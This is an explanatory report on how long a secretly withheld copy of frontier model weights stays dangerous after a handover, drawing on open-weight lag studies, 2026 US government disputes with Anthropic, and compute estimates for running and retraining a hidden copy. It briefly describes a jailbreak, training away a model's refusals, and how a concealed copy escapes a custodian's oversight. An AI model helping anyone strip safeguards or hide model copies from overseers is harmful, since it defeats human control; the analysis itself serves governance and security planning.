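# Whether secretly withheld frontier model weights stay dangerous after control passes to another custodian

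## What a withheld copy is, and the ways it could do harm

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a handful of companies can build them. The core of such a model is its weights, which are billions of numbers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model independently. Control over these models may one day pass from the company that trained them to a state, or from a state to an international body, with the old holder promising to keep nothing. A withheld copy is a copy of the weights that the old holder secretly keeps despite that promise.

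The longer a withheld copy stays dangerous, the more thoroughly the new custodian (whoever takes control) has to search for it. A check that usually finds copies may be good enough if a copy is close to harmless after a year, but if it stays dangerous for decades, one missed drive could defeat the purpose of the handover.

### The file, and what it leaves out

A developer produces the weights by training, which adjusts these numbers over weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file whose size is the number of weights times the space each one takes up, commonly one or two bytes. The leading companies mostly don't disclose how many weights their best models have, but a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A model with ten trillion would need several drives.

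Model weights are numbers stored in files, so copying them leaves the original unchanged and produces an identical model. A handover therefore shows that the new custodian has the weights, but not whether the old holder still has them too. A company with millions of customers will also have the weights on many machines and in backups before anyone there considers hiding a copy.

The file also does not degrade over time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out unrebutted evidence from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to that evidence, a Claude model on someone else's systems cannot degrade or change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot update it like ordinary software, and has to train a new model and replace the old one. A withheld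 copy would therefore be as capable in its fifth year as on its first day, and its original developer could not switch it off remotely.

A laboratory has more than weights, though. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, distinguishes weights from "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make models better. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and they leak through casual conversation and conference talks, so no handover can collect them all. A former holder that gives up every copy of the weights still has staff who know how to train another model, and it may still have some chips.

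This limits what the hidden copy itself adds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, across language models from 2012 to 2023. If that rate held, a team with the know-how and no copy could retrain an equivalent model two years later with about an eighth of the original computing power. The copy would save them that eighth, along with the months of training and the risk that someone notices a large data centre at work. (The weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so a copy in a stranger's hands gives away a little of the know-how as well.)

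It is less clear how well the know-how survives a handover. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who reports having spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that these labs have no settled recipe and that their results depend on luck, a few scarce specialists and how particular teams work together. If that is right, a former holder keeps much of its know-how as long as its team stays together, but may have little besides the file if its researchers scatter to other jobs. This is one insider's impression, but it fits RAND's account of the knowledge as held mostly by people.

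A custodian serious enough to demand the weights would probably take over or monitor the largest data centres too. The former holder would also lose its customers, along with the usage data that, according to jhallard, feeds each new generation of models. It would have no successor model unless it trained one in secret.

A withheld copy also loses most of its safeguards, which makes it more dangerous. According to the court's order, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behaviour, software that watches for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Only the effects of training are stored in the file, and a holder with the right skills can try to train those away. Nobody except the people hiding the copy is in a position to monitor it.

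### From laboratory to state, and from state to international body

When a laboratory hands its models to a state, the new custodian has legal authority over the old one. It can search premises, compel testimony, prosecute, and protect any of the company's employees who decide to talk. An international body that takes over a state's models is in a weaker position than the state. The state has classified facilities and intelligence services, can order its own people to keep quiet, and can pay for a hidden data centre from a secret budget, while the body would have only the access its members agreed to give it. A check that would worry a company might therefore not worry a government, even if both had withheld the same file.

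Neither transfer has to happen in one step. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalization" obscures more precise questions about custody, access and who decides on a model's release. It expects the United States to begin with mandatory reporting, then require government permission for some training runs and deployments, and then move to classified development in secure facilities. It expects outright seizure only if those measures fail or a crisis hits. On that path there may be no clear handover date. The state and the company would both hold working copies for years, and someone would later have to establish how many copies there were.

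The international version is further off. The same article reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has raised the idea of coordination modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States mostly keep the nuclear material that the IAEA supervises, so a body that took custody of weights would have to do much more than the IAEA does.

### The American disputes of 2026

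Two disputes in 2026 made custody a practical question in the United States, although neither was a handover in the full sense.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. That Korean War-era law lets the president direct private industry. Anthropic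 refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and in March the department's chief information officer ordered its products removed from all department systems within 180 days.

A couple of days before the deadline, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, described two things the department might want. One was the same Claude, with the same weights but without the contractual limits. The other was for Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused certain tasks, which he thought would be legally harder to compel. Neither would have required Anthropic to give up its own copies.

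Anthropic had probably handed over copies of weights under contract well before the quarrel, while keeping the originals. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in deployment stops at "providing the model" to the department or a main contractor. That phrase does not mention weights, and outside cloud companies are also involved, so it is hard to tell whose machines hold them. But a model that runs where its maker cannot reach it must have its weights there.

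The removal order comes closer to the problem of a withheld copy than the original demand does. It requires the department to get rid of a model it holds, but Anthropic cannot see into the department's systems and has no technical means of its own to confirm that every copy is gone. Anthropic offered to keep supplying models and engineers' support during the transition, which would help the department switch but would not let Anthropic check what remained on a classified network afterwards. This difficulty does not suggest bad faith by the department, since it arises with any copy on a system that the model's maker cannot inspect.

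The courts have split. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and called the government's actions unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a different and broader statute (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The majority relied on Anthropic's ability to enforce its restrictions through training. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage" when needed. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government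 urged the judges in November to refuse. The litigation concerns what the government may do to a supplier whose terms it rejects, and does not settle who may hold a frontier model.

After wanting more access to a model in February, the government wanted less in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a 12 June directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including those among its own employees, to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled a working cyber weapon; Anthropic said it had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. The Commerce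 Department withdrew its licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after the directive, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments.

There is no sign that any weights moved in June. As Rozenshtein points out, when a company serves a model over the internet, customers send requests and receive answers, and the weights never leave the company's servers. That is also why the shutdown was so quick. It depended on the company obeying and on all users going through its servers. Such an order would not affect a copy that the government did not know existed.

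### Misuse, a head start, leverage

Misuse is the most direct way for a withheld copy to do harm. The holder, a single employee acting alone, or a thief could run the model to break into computer networks, for example, or to help make a pathogen. If a secret copy is stolen, the holder can hardly report the theft without admitting to having kept the copy.

The old holder could also use the copy for a head start on renewed development. This matters most under a halt, an enforced stop to the development of more capable models, because other developers would not have advanced in the meantime. The holder could resume training from the weights it kept, or use the model as a research assistant. Most daily work at a frontier laboratory is software development, jhallard notes, so a better coding model speeds up the engineers who build its successor. The staff's know-how would give some head start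 even without a copy, so an estimate of the copy's effect should include only the additional head start it provides.

Third, a withheld copy could give a state bargaining leverage. If others believe the state has a working frontier model, it may get better terms in a negotiation without running the model. But a copy gives no leverage if nobody suspects it exists, and a holder who announces one admits to breaking the agreement.

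In each case it matters whether the danger is relative or absolute. Relative danger depends on being ahead of rivals or defenders, and falls as they catch up. For example, a model that finds software flaws nobody else can find is a serious weapon, but it is much less useful to an attacker once the software's maintainers have an equal or better model and have fixed the flaws it would find. Anthropic argued along these lines in June when it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

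Absolute danger depends only on what the model can do. If a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, the mere existence of a better model in someone else's hands would not protect anyone from the result. Protection would have to come from measures such as vaccines, disease surveillance and controls on laboratory supplies, so the danger would last until those improved.

jhallard describes access to an existing model, won by government pressure on a laboratory, as "a depreciating asset": behind the best closed models within a quarter, and within a year at risk of falling behind what capable hobbyists can run at home. The timings belong to an invented scenario, and the measured lag between frontier and freely downloadable models is a better guide. They also concern relative danger only, and assume that everyone else keeps building. Under a halt nobody overtakes the hidden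 copy. Defenders could still use the models they have to repair their systems, but the copy's rank among models would hold for as long as the halt did.

### What has to be true at once

A copy is dangerous at a given moment only if four conditions hold. First, its holder can run it, which takes suitable chips, electricity and some engineers. Second, the model can do something harmful that the holder could not do as easily without it. Third, defences against that harm are not yet adequate. Fourth, the holder is willing to use the copy, knowing that doing so may reveal its existence.

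The four conditions are linked, so assigning each a modest probability and multiplying them together would give a misleadingly small result. A holder that hid a copy has already accepted a large risk and has probably thought about the chips needed to run it. The conditions also change in different ways over the years. What the file can do stays roughly fixed, apart from improvements the holder makes. Defences tend to get better, while running a given model tends to get cheaper. The holder's willingness to use the copy can rise suddenly with a war or a change of government. The danger could therefore rise for a while even as the model becomes outdated.

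No known case tests any of this directly. There is no public record of a full handover of frontier models, and a holder who successfully concealed a copy would leave nothing to study. The available evidence comes from related cases that each differ from a withheld copy in an important way. Freely downloadable models show how fast capabilities spread and what people do with weights that nobody controls, but defenders can study those models, unlike a secret one. Experiments with older models show what a fixed file can still do, though only on targets the experimenters picked. States that promised to give up weapons and kept some show how concealment works and how others discover it, but they could not duplicate a warhead by copying a file.

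## Trend measurements: how fast a capability lead shrinks

A withheld copy becomes outdated only as other developers improve their models. Researchers have measured how long it takes to catch up, but only among models that companies released. They measure how many months open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, lag behind closed models, which customers can use but whose weights the company keeps.

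### Counting the months

To measure a lag, researchers take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scores as well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. If the earliest closed model with the same score came out in February, the lag is four months.

How fast a capability lead appears to shrink depends on which tests are used and how close two scores must be to count as equal. A single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores about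 162. These scores are estimates, and a frontier model's true score could easily be two or three points higher or lower.

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with an average gap of 7 index points. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the remaining difference in scores could be statistical noise. But the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, and in the summer of 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

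Epoch AI repeated the measurement in May 2026 with a different procedure. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last day on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To test significance, it redrew the benchmark scores at random many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the models as level if the open-weight one won in at least 5% of the redraws. The lag averaged four months and the gap averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The 5% rule is lenient, since a model that loses in nine redraws out of ten still passes. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

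The rise from three months to four is too small to mean much, given the width of the first interval and the change of procedure. The gap in points is also uncertain. In the May data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by just under 8 points. In the data Epoch AI used on 1 September, the same two models are almost 11 points apart, because new benchmark results had changed the estimates. The gap also narrows when a strong open-weight model appears and widens again with the next closed one. By 1 September, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which was only about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.

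### Hacking skill, and who can run the result

A custodian worried about misuse will care more about particular skills than about a general average. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested hacking ability since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short security tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it.

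AISI also ran the models against simulated networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The overall range of four to seven months comes from this result. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a range of six to ten months. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Still, a withheld copy's lead may last longer in complete attacks than on short tasks.

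The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 with its own benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matches the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and it matches the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. The two institutes' agreement on hacking suggests that the method is sound. But they tested the same open-weight model, so their agreement doesn't show that the next open-weight model will be equally close.

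AISI cautioned that its result could not predict whether open-weight models would follow two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Axios covered it in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). In October, *Open-weight models*, a page of Epoch AI's collected findings, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a hacking version of the index. That means that at its release, the model was at the level closed models had reached before the April jumps. Because the tests were different, this doesn't prove that the lag has grown since AISI's measurement, but it doesn't support the idea that the lag keeps shrinking.

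The strongest case for a shrinking lag comes from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, choose benchmarks typical of each, and measure how long an open-weight model took to match the first closed model of the era. They conclude that the time halved from one era to the next. In the second era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. In the third, open-weight models passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after six. But three eras allow only two halvings, and the second depends on starting from Opus 4.5, since measured against GPT-5.2 the time fell from 8.5 months to six.

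Their account of why the gap opens and closes is more useful here than the trend. A frontier laboratory finds a new approach, uses it to train an impressive model and deploys that model widely. Competitors then work out the approach and use it in their own models. If that is right, the timing of a handover matters, because a copy withheld just after such an advance would keep its lead longer than one withheld when competitors had nearly caught up.

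Most open-weight models near the frontier need a server with several expensive chips, so most people can't run them even though they are free to download. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 to match frontier performance. It considered only models that fit in the card's memory, with at most about 40 billion weights compressed to roughly half a byte each. The average lag was between six and eight months on three benchmark measures and about 12 months on a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI added that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer.

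Newer scores suggest a lag near the upper end of that range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, is within the size limit at 35 billion weights and scores 145.0 in Epoch AI's September data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model released a little over 12 months earlier, in March 2025, scores 144.6. This comparison uses only one pair of models and a stricter matching method than the 2025 study, so it can't show whether the lag has changed.

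### An eight-point lead

Suppose a withheld copy is 8 index points ahead of the best model outsiders can get, the average gap in early 2026, and outsiders gain 15 points a year. They would catch up in 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months. Epoch AI puts the frontier's actual pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that rate outsiders would need 6.9 months. Both figures assume that followers improve about as fast as leaders, which is consistent with the gap staying at 7 or 8 points across the two studies.

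Epoch AI measured a lag of four months for the same 8-point gap, compared with the calculated 6.4. Most of the difference comes from its generous definition of "level". At 15 points a year, four months of progress closes 5 points of the gap, so a model in effect counts as level while it is still 3 points behind. Under the stricter definition, the measured lag is six months. The small remaining difference is expected because capability rises in jumps as models are released, while the calculation assumes steady progress.

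Another difference matters more for a withheld copy. The published lag runs back from an open-weight model's release to the last day when its level of capability was still the best in the world. The closed model that set that level may have come out months earlier. For a withheld copy, the relevant wait runs forward from the handover to the day others reach its level. If the handover came soon after the model's release, that wait would be longer than the published lag.

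The September scores can also be used to measure how long past models stayed ahead of open-weight models. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and an open-weight model first beat its score nine months later. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each stayed ahead for eight months. GPT-5.3 Codex stayed ahead for only five, because Kimi K3 overtook it and Gemini 3 Pro at the same time. Five to nine months is therefore a better estimate than four for how long a copy of a newly released frontier model would keep its lead.

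Open-weight models are the right comparison for misuse, because they determine what an attacker can get without the copy. For a head start in developing new models, the right comparison is other frontier laboratories, and a lead over them is much shorter. Thirteen models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, so a record lasted about 53 days on average. A laboratory that hid the world's best model while its competitors carried on would probably have lost first place within a few months.

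### Why a copy's lead could last longer

All of these studies compare released models, but a laboratory hiding a copy would presumably choose its best model, released or not. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They assume a delay of 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5. Adding delays of this size to the strict six-month lag gives a lead of roughly ten to thirteen months at the end of training. That is probably too high, because the makers of open-weight models also have finished models they haven't released. Only the difference between the leading laboratories' delays and those of the open-weight makers should be added, and nobody outside these companies knows that difference.

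Public benchmarks are another reason to expect a longer lead, because a developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark, which raises the score more than the underlying skill. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 provides some of the clearest evidence. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 91.4% against 92.9% for Mythos Preview. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language, it scored 41.7% against 80.1%. The gap is smaller on GPQA Diamond partly because every strong model does well on it, which leaves little room for a difference. But GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own test.

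Epoch AI also lists weaker results on private benchmarks as a reason its four-month estimate may understate the true lag. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could score higher than Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. AISI, however, probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, which would make the lag look longer.

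It is also unclear how much of the catching up depends on access to the frontier models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which it can collect through an ordinary customer account. Cloutier and colleagues name distillation as one reason nothing stays secret for long. In an April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI asks whether Chinese and open-model companies can keep up through distillation and talent. None of the lag studies separates the effect of distillation from that of the followers' own research and computing power.

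A strict custodian could cut this supply off by closing the models to outside users. Followers would keep the outputs they had already collected and could still learn from one another, but they would get nothing from newer closed models. They also couldn't see what a new model can do and work out how its makers did it. As a hypothetical example, if a third of a 15-point yearly gain came from such access, the gain would fall to 10 points and an 8-point lead would last 9.6 months. The true share could be much smaller or larger. The measured lags come from a period when followers could query most frontier models, and tight custody would end that access.

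When open-weight models match a withheld copy, its holder loses the advantage it gave, but the copy remains as dangerous as before. Finding it would no longer remove that danger, because anyone could download the same capability. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Defenders have no such time against the holder of a withheld copy, who has the capability from the first day.

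### When everyone else stops

Every figure so far is based on other developers continuing to advance. A handover might come with a halt to that progress, or even be intended to cause one. The yearly gain in the calculation would then fall, and the lead would last correspondingly longer.

| Yearly gain of other developers, in index points | Time to close an 8-point lead |
|---|---|
| 15 | 6.4 months |
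| 14 (frontier since September 2024) | 6.9 months |
| 6 | 16 months |
| 2 | 4 years |
| 0 | never |

Epoch AI found the pace in the 6-point row among models without "reasoning", the training that makes a model work through a problem step by step before it answers. A return to that pace would make the lead last more than twice as long, even without a halt. A temporary complete halt would add its full length to the time the lead usually lasts. With a five-year halt and a 15-point pace afterwards, others would match the copy about five and a half years after the handover.

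How fast the lead shrinks depends heavily on which developers the halt binds. The summer of 2024 roughly shows what happens when only the leaders slow down. After GPT-4, Cloutier and colleagues write, OpenAI focused on making the model cheaper and faster, and the frontier rose little. Open-weight developers kept going, and the gap closed. A handover that stopped one country's laboratories while foreign ones carried on would have a similar effect. The foreign developers would reach the copy's level in time, though perhaps more slowly if they could no longer learn from the models now in custody.

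A halt could also be a ceiling that bars anyone from building a model more capable than today's best but lets everyone reach that level. A withheld copy of that model would then lose its lead too, possibly within a year or so. A freeze on all large training runs would instead mostly preserve the copy's 8-point lead for as long as the freeze lasted. Some erosion would still be likely, because the efficiency gains in RAND's study would let developers do more with whatever computing power the rules still allowed. A halt that also covered research would prevent most of this erosion, and so would preserve the lead best.

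The custodian would hold the same weights, so under a freeze the secret copy would be no better than the best model in lawful hands. This would limit what its holder could do, provided the custodian uses its own models for defence rather than locking them away, but only while the copy stays unchanged. A holder willing to keep a secret copy may also be willing to break the freeze and train it further. Z.ai, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that every gain over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model. The copy would then become more capable than the custodian's own models, because everyone who obeyed the freeze would have stopped improving theirs.

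Nobody has measured how a general halt in development would affect a capability lead, because there has never been such a halt, but the direction is clear from the arithmetic. If development continues, a missed copy loses most of its relative danger within about a year. If the handover brings a freeze, a missed copy matters throughout the freeze and for some months afterwards. An international body would be the custodian most likely to impose a freeze on everybody, but it would also have the weakest powers to search for any copies a state had kept.

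## Compute accounting: what it takes to run and update a withheld model

A withheld copy does nothing until its holder loads it onto suitable chips. The number of chips needed to run the copy determines who could use it, and the number needed to train it further determines whether an old copy could keep up with newer models. Engineers estimate both numbers with three simple approximations.

### Three approximations and a worked example

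Language models process and generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, the chips multiply each weight in use by a number and add the result to a running total, so each of these weights requires two operations. Most recent large models are "mixtures of experts", which divide their weights into many groups and send each token through only a few of them. The weights used to process a token are called active weights.

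- Running the model takes about 2 × active weights operations per token.
- Training it takes about 6 × active weights × training tokens. The extra four operations come from working backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change.
- Holding it in memory takes total weights × bytes per weight, because the next token may need any of the groups.

These formulas leave out some computation, such as relating each new token to everything earlier in a long document, but they're accurate enough to compare a laptop with a data centre.

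DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model released in September 2026, is among the newest models for which all the necessary figures are public. The paper *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) lists 552 billion weights in the model's main body and another 196 billion in a kind of look-up memory. The model uses 16 billion of them to write a token and 8 billion to read one, and its developers trained it on 45 trillion tokens. Pre-training, the initial training, therefore took about 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion = 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing a billion tokens, enough to fill several thousand novels, takes 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/135,000 as many.

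The result is similar for DeepSeek-V3, an older model from 2024. It has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and writing a billion tokens takes 7.4 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of about 44,000 to 1. The number of active weights cancels out, so the ratio is three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens written. V4.1-Flash would therefore have to write 135 trillion tokens before running it had taken as many operations as training it.

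| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Operations to pre-train | Operations to write a billion tokens | Memory at one byte per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.67 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.75 TB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | – | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 TB |
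| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 TB |

The figures for Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, come from Amazon's announcement, which eTeknix reprints in *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. The announcement omits the number of training tokens, so Ergo's training compute is unknown, as is usual for closed models. The figures for Kimi K3 come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

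### From operations to chips

Memory sets the minimum number of chips. Amazon offers Ergo in three versions that store each weight in roughly two bytes, one byte or half a byte, with file sizes of 2.22 TB, 1.17 TB and 626 GB. The smallest is a little larger than half a byte per weight would imply, because compressed files also carry scaling factors and usually keep some weights at higher precision. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* lists a minimum of 16 chips for the largest version, eight of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for the middle one, and four of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips for the smallest. One server can therefore run a model with over a trillion weights. The server would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars, which a criminal group could afford and a state could afford easily.

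The chips don't have to be new. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports tests of that model, which has 284 billion weights (13 billion active), on a server with four AMD MI250 accelerators, a 2021 design. The server generated 89 tokens per second for one user and 1,327 per second in total for 64 simultaneous users. The higher rate would produce a billion tokens in under nine days. The server processed long inputs at about 10,000 tokens per second.

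These speeds also show that formulas that count only operations underestimate the hardware needed to run a hidden copy. Writing 1,327 tokens per second should take about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, only about 2% of what AMD says the four accelerators can do. When a model writes, the chips spend most of their time fetching weights from memory. When it reads, they can process many tokens for each fetch, and the same server reached about 18%. Still, a factor of ten or so makes little difference to a ratio of 135,000.

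Companies serve their models faster than a small hidden installation could. A footnote in Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 lists 115 tokens per second for that model and 40 for Kimi K3, while Amazon claims more than 400 for Ergo on Amazon's own chips. Customers pay for speed, but an attacker can often let a job run overnight. noze describes a program called colibri that runs the 753-billion-weight GLM-5.2 on about 25 GB of ordinary computer memory by fetching the model's expert groups from disk as needed. That is probably too slow for anything ambitious, but it means there is no firm minimum number of chips below which a copy is useless.

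### Keeping old weights current

GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can improve a model without training a new base model. Pre-training on trillions of tokens produces the base model, and post-training trains it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and both use the same base model.

Z.ai reports large gains from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that test whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours each, up from 29. On Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests long command-line tasks, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The gain was smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where the score with search tools rose from 54.7 to 62.5.

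These are Z.ai's own figures, and CAISI had already found the previous model weaker at coding than the company claimed. Amazon (2026) provides a partial check, but Amazon is a competitor and chose the tests. On unpublished software tasks from Amazon's businesses, GLM-5.3 scored 44.3, slightly ahead of Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 at 40.8 but far behind the newer Opus 5.5 at 85.3. On a public set of scientific computing tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 5.7, Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2. Post-training seems to have improved the old base a lot in the skills it targeted and much less in others.

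Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The company also built practice tasks that resembled "real units of expert work", a phrase quoted by Constellation Research.

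The computation needed depends on how much the model practices. Each token takes two operations per active weight when the model writes it and another six when the model learns from it, eight in all. If the holder of a model like V4.1-Flash had it make a million attempts at 100,000 tokens each, this would take about 1.3 × 10²² operations, or 0.3% of the computation used in pre-training. Z.ai hasn't said how much computation it used, and a serious attempt to match GLM-5.3's gains could need many times more than this example. Even a hundred times more would be about a third of the computation used in pre-training.

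Fine-tuning on fixed examples takes even less compute, because the text already exists. Training on a billion tokens of examples would take about 10²⁰ operations, or a few hours on one current server. But it needs a lot of memory, because standard methods store recent changes to each weight as well as the weight itself, which takes about 16 bytes per weight. For V4.1-Flash this comes to 12 TB, or about nine servers with eight chips each. A holder with one server could instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. This is usually enough to change a model's manner or weaken its refusals, but may not be enough to teach it difficult new skills.

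For a holder with a few dozen chips, chips are therefore not the main obstacle to updating a copy. Practice tasks and skilled people may be harder to get. DeepSeek-AI writes that all the substantive changes in its post-training of V4.1-Flash were in the data, with automated systems producing tasks on a large scale, and that it used no new algorithms. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier*, attributes Z.ai's success mainly to a skilled team with close ties to Tsinghua University, along with a fast release schedule. He doubts that copying other models' outputs was the major factor, because copying doesn't give a company the practice environments or the systems to run them.

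A former laboratory would have those things on the day of the handover, and might quietly keep its practice environments along with the weights. A custodian looking for model files could easily miss the environments, which are ordinary software. A thief or a lone employee would have to build or buy them. Lambert reports that American data companies already sell such environments to Chinese laboratories, but a secret buyer would leave records with its suppliers. The task is easier if the holder wants only one skill. Hacking is particularly suitable because a program can check whether an attack worked, whereas checking a biological protocol requires a biology laboratory.

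Other developers have also made quick gains this way. The French company Mistral raised its Large 4 model's coding and cyber-defence scores with three more weeks of training, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. DeepSeek released an improved V4.1-Flash about five weeks after the original. It credited the improvement to reinforcement learning, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*.

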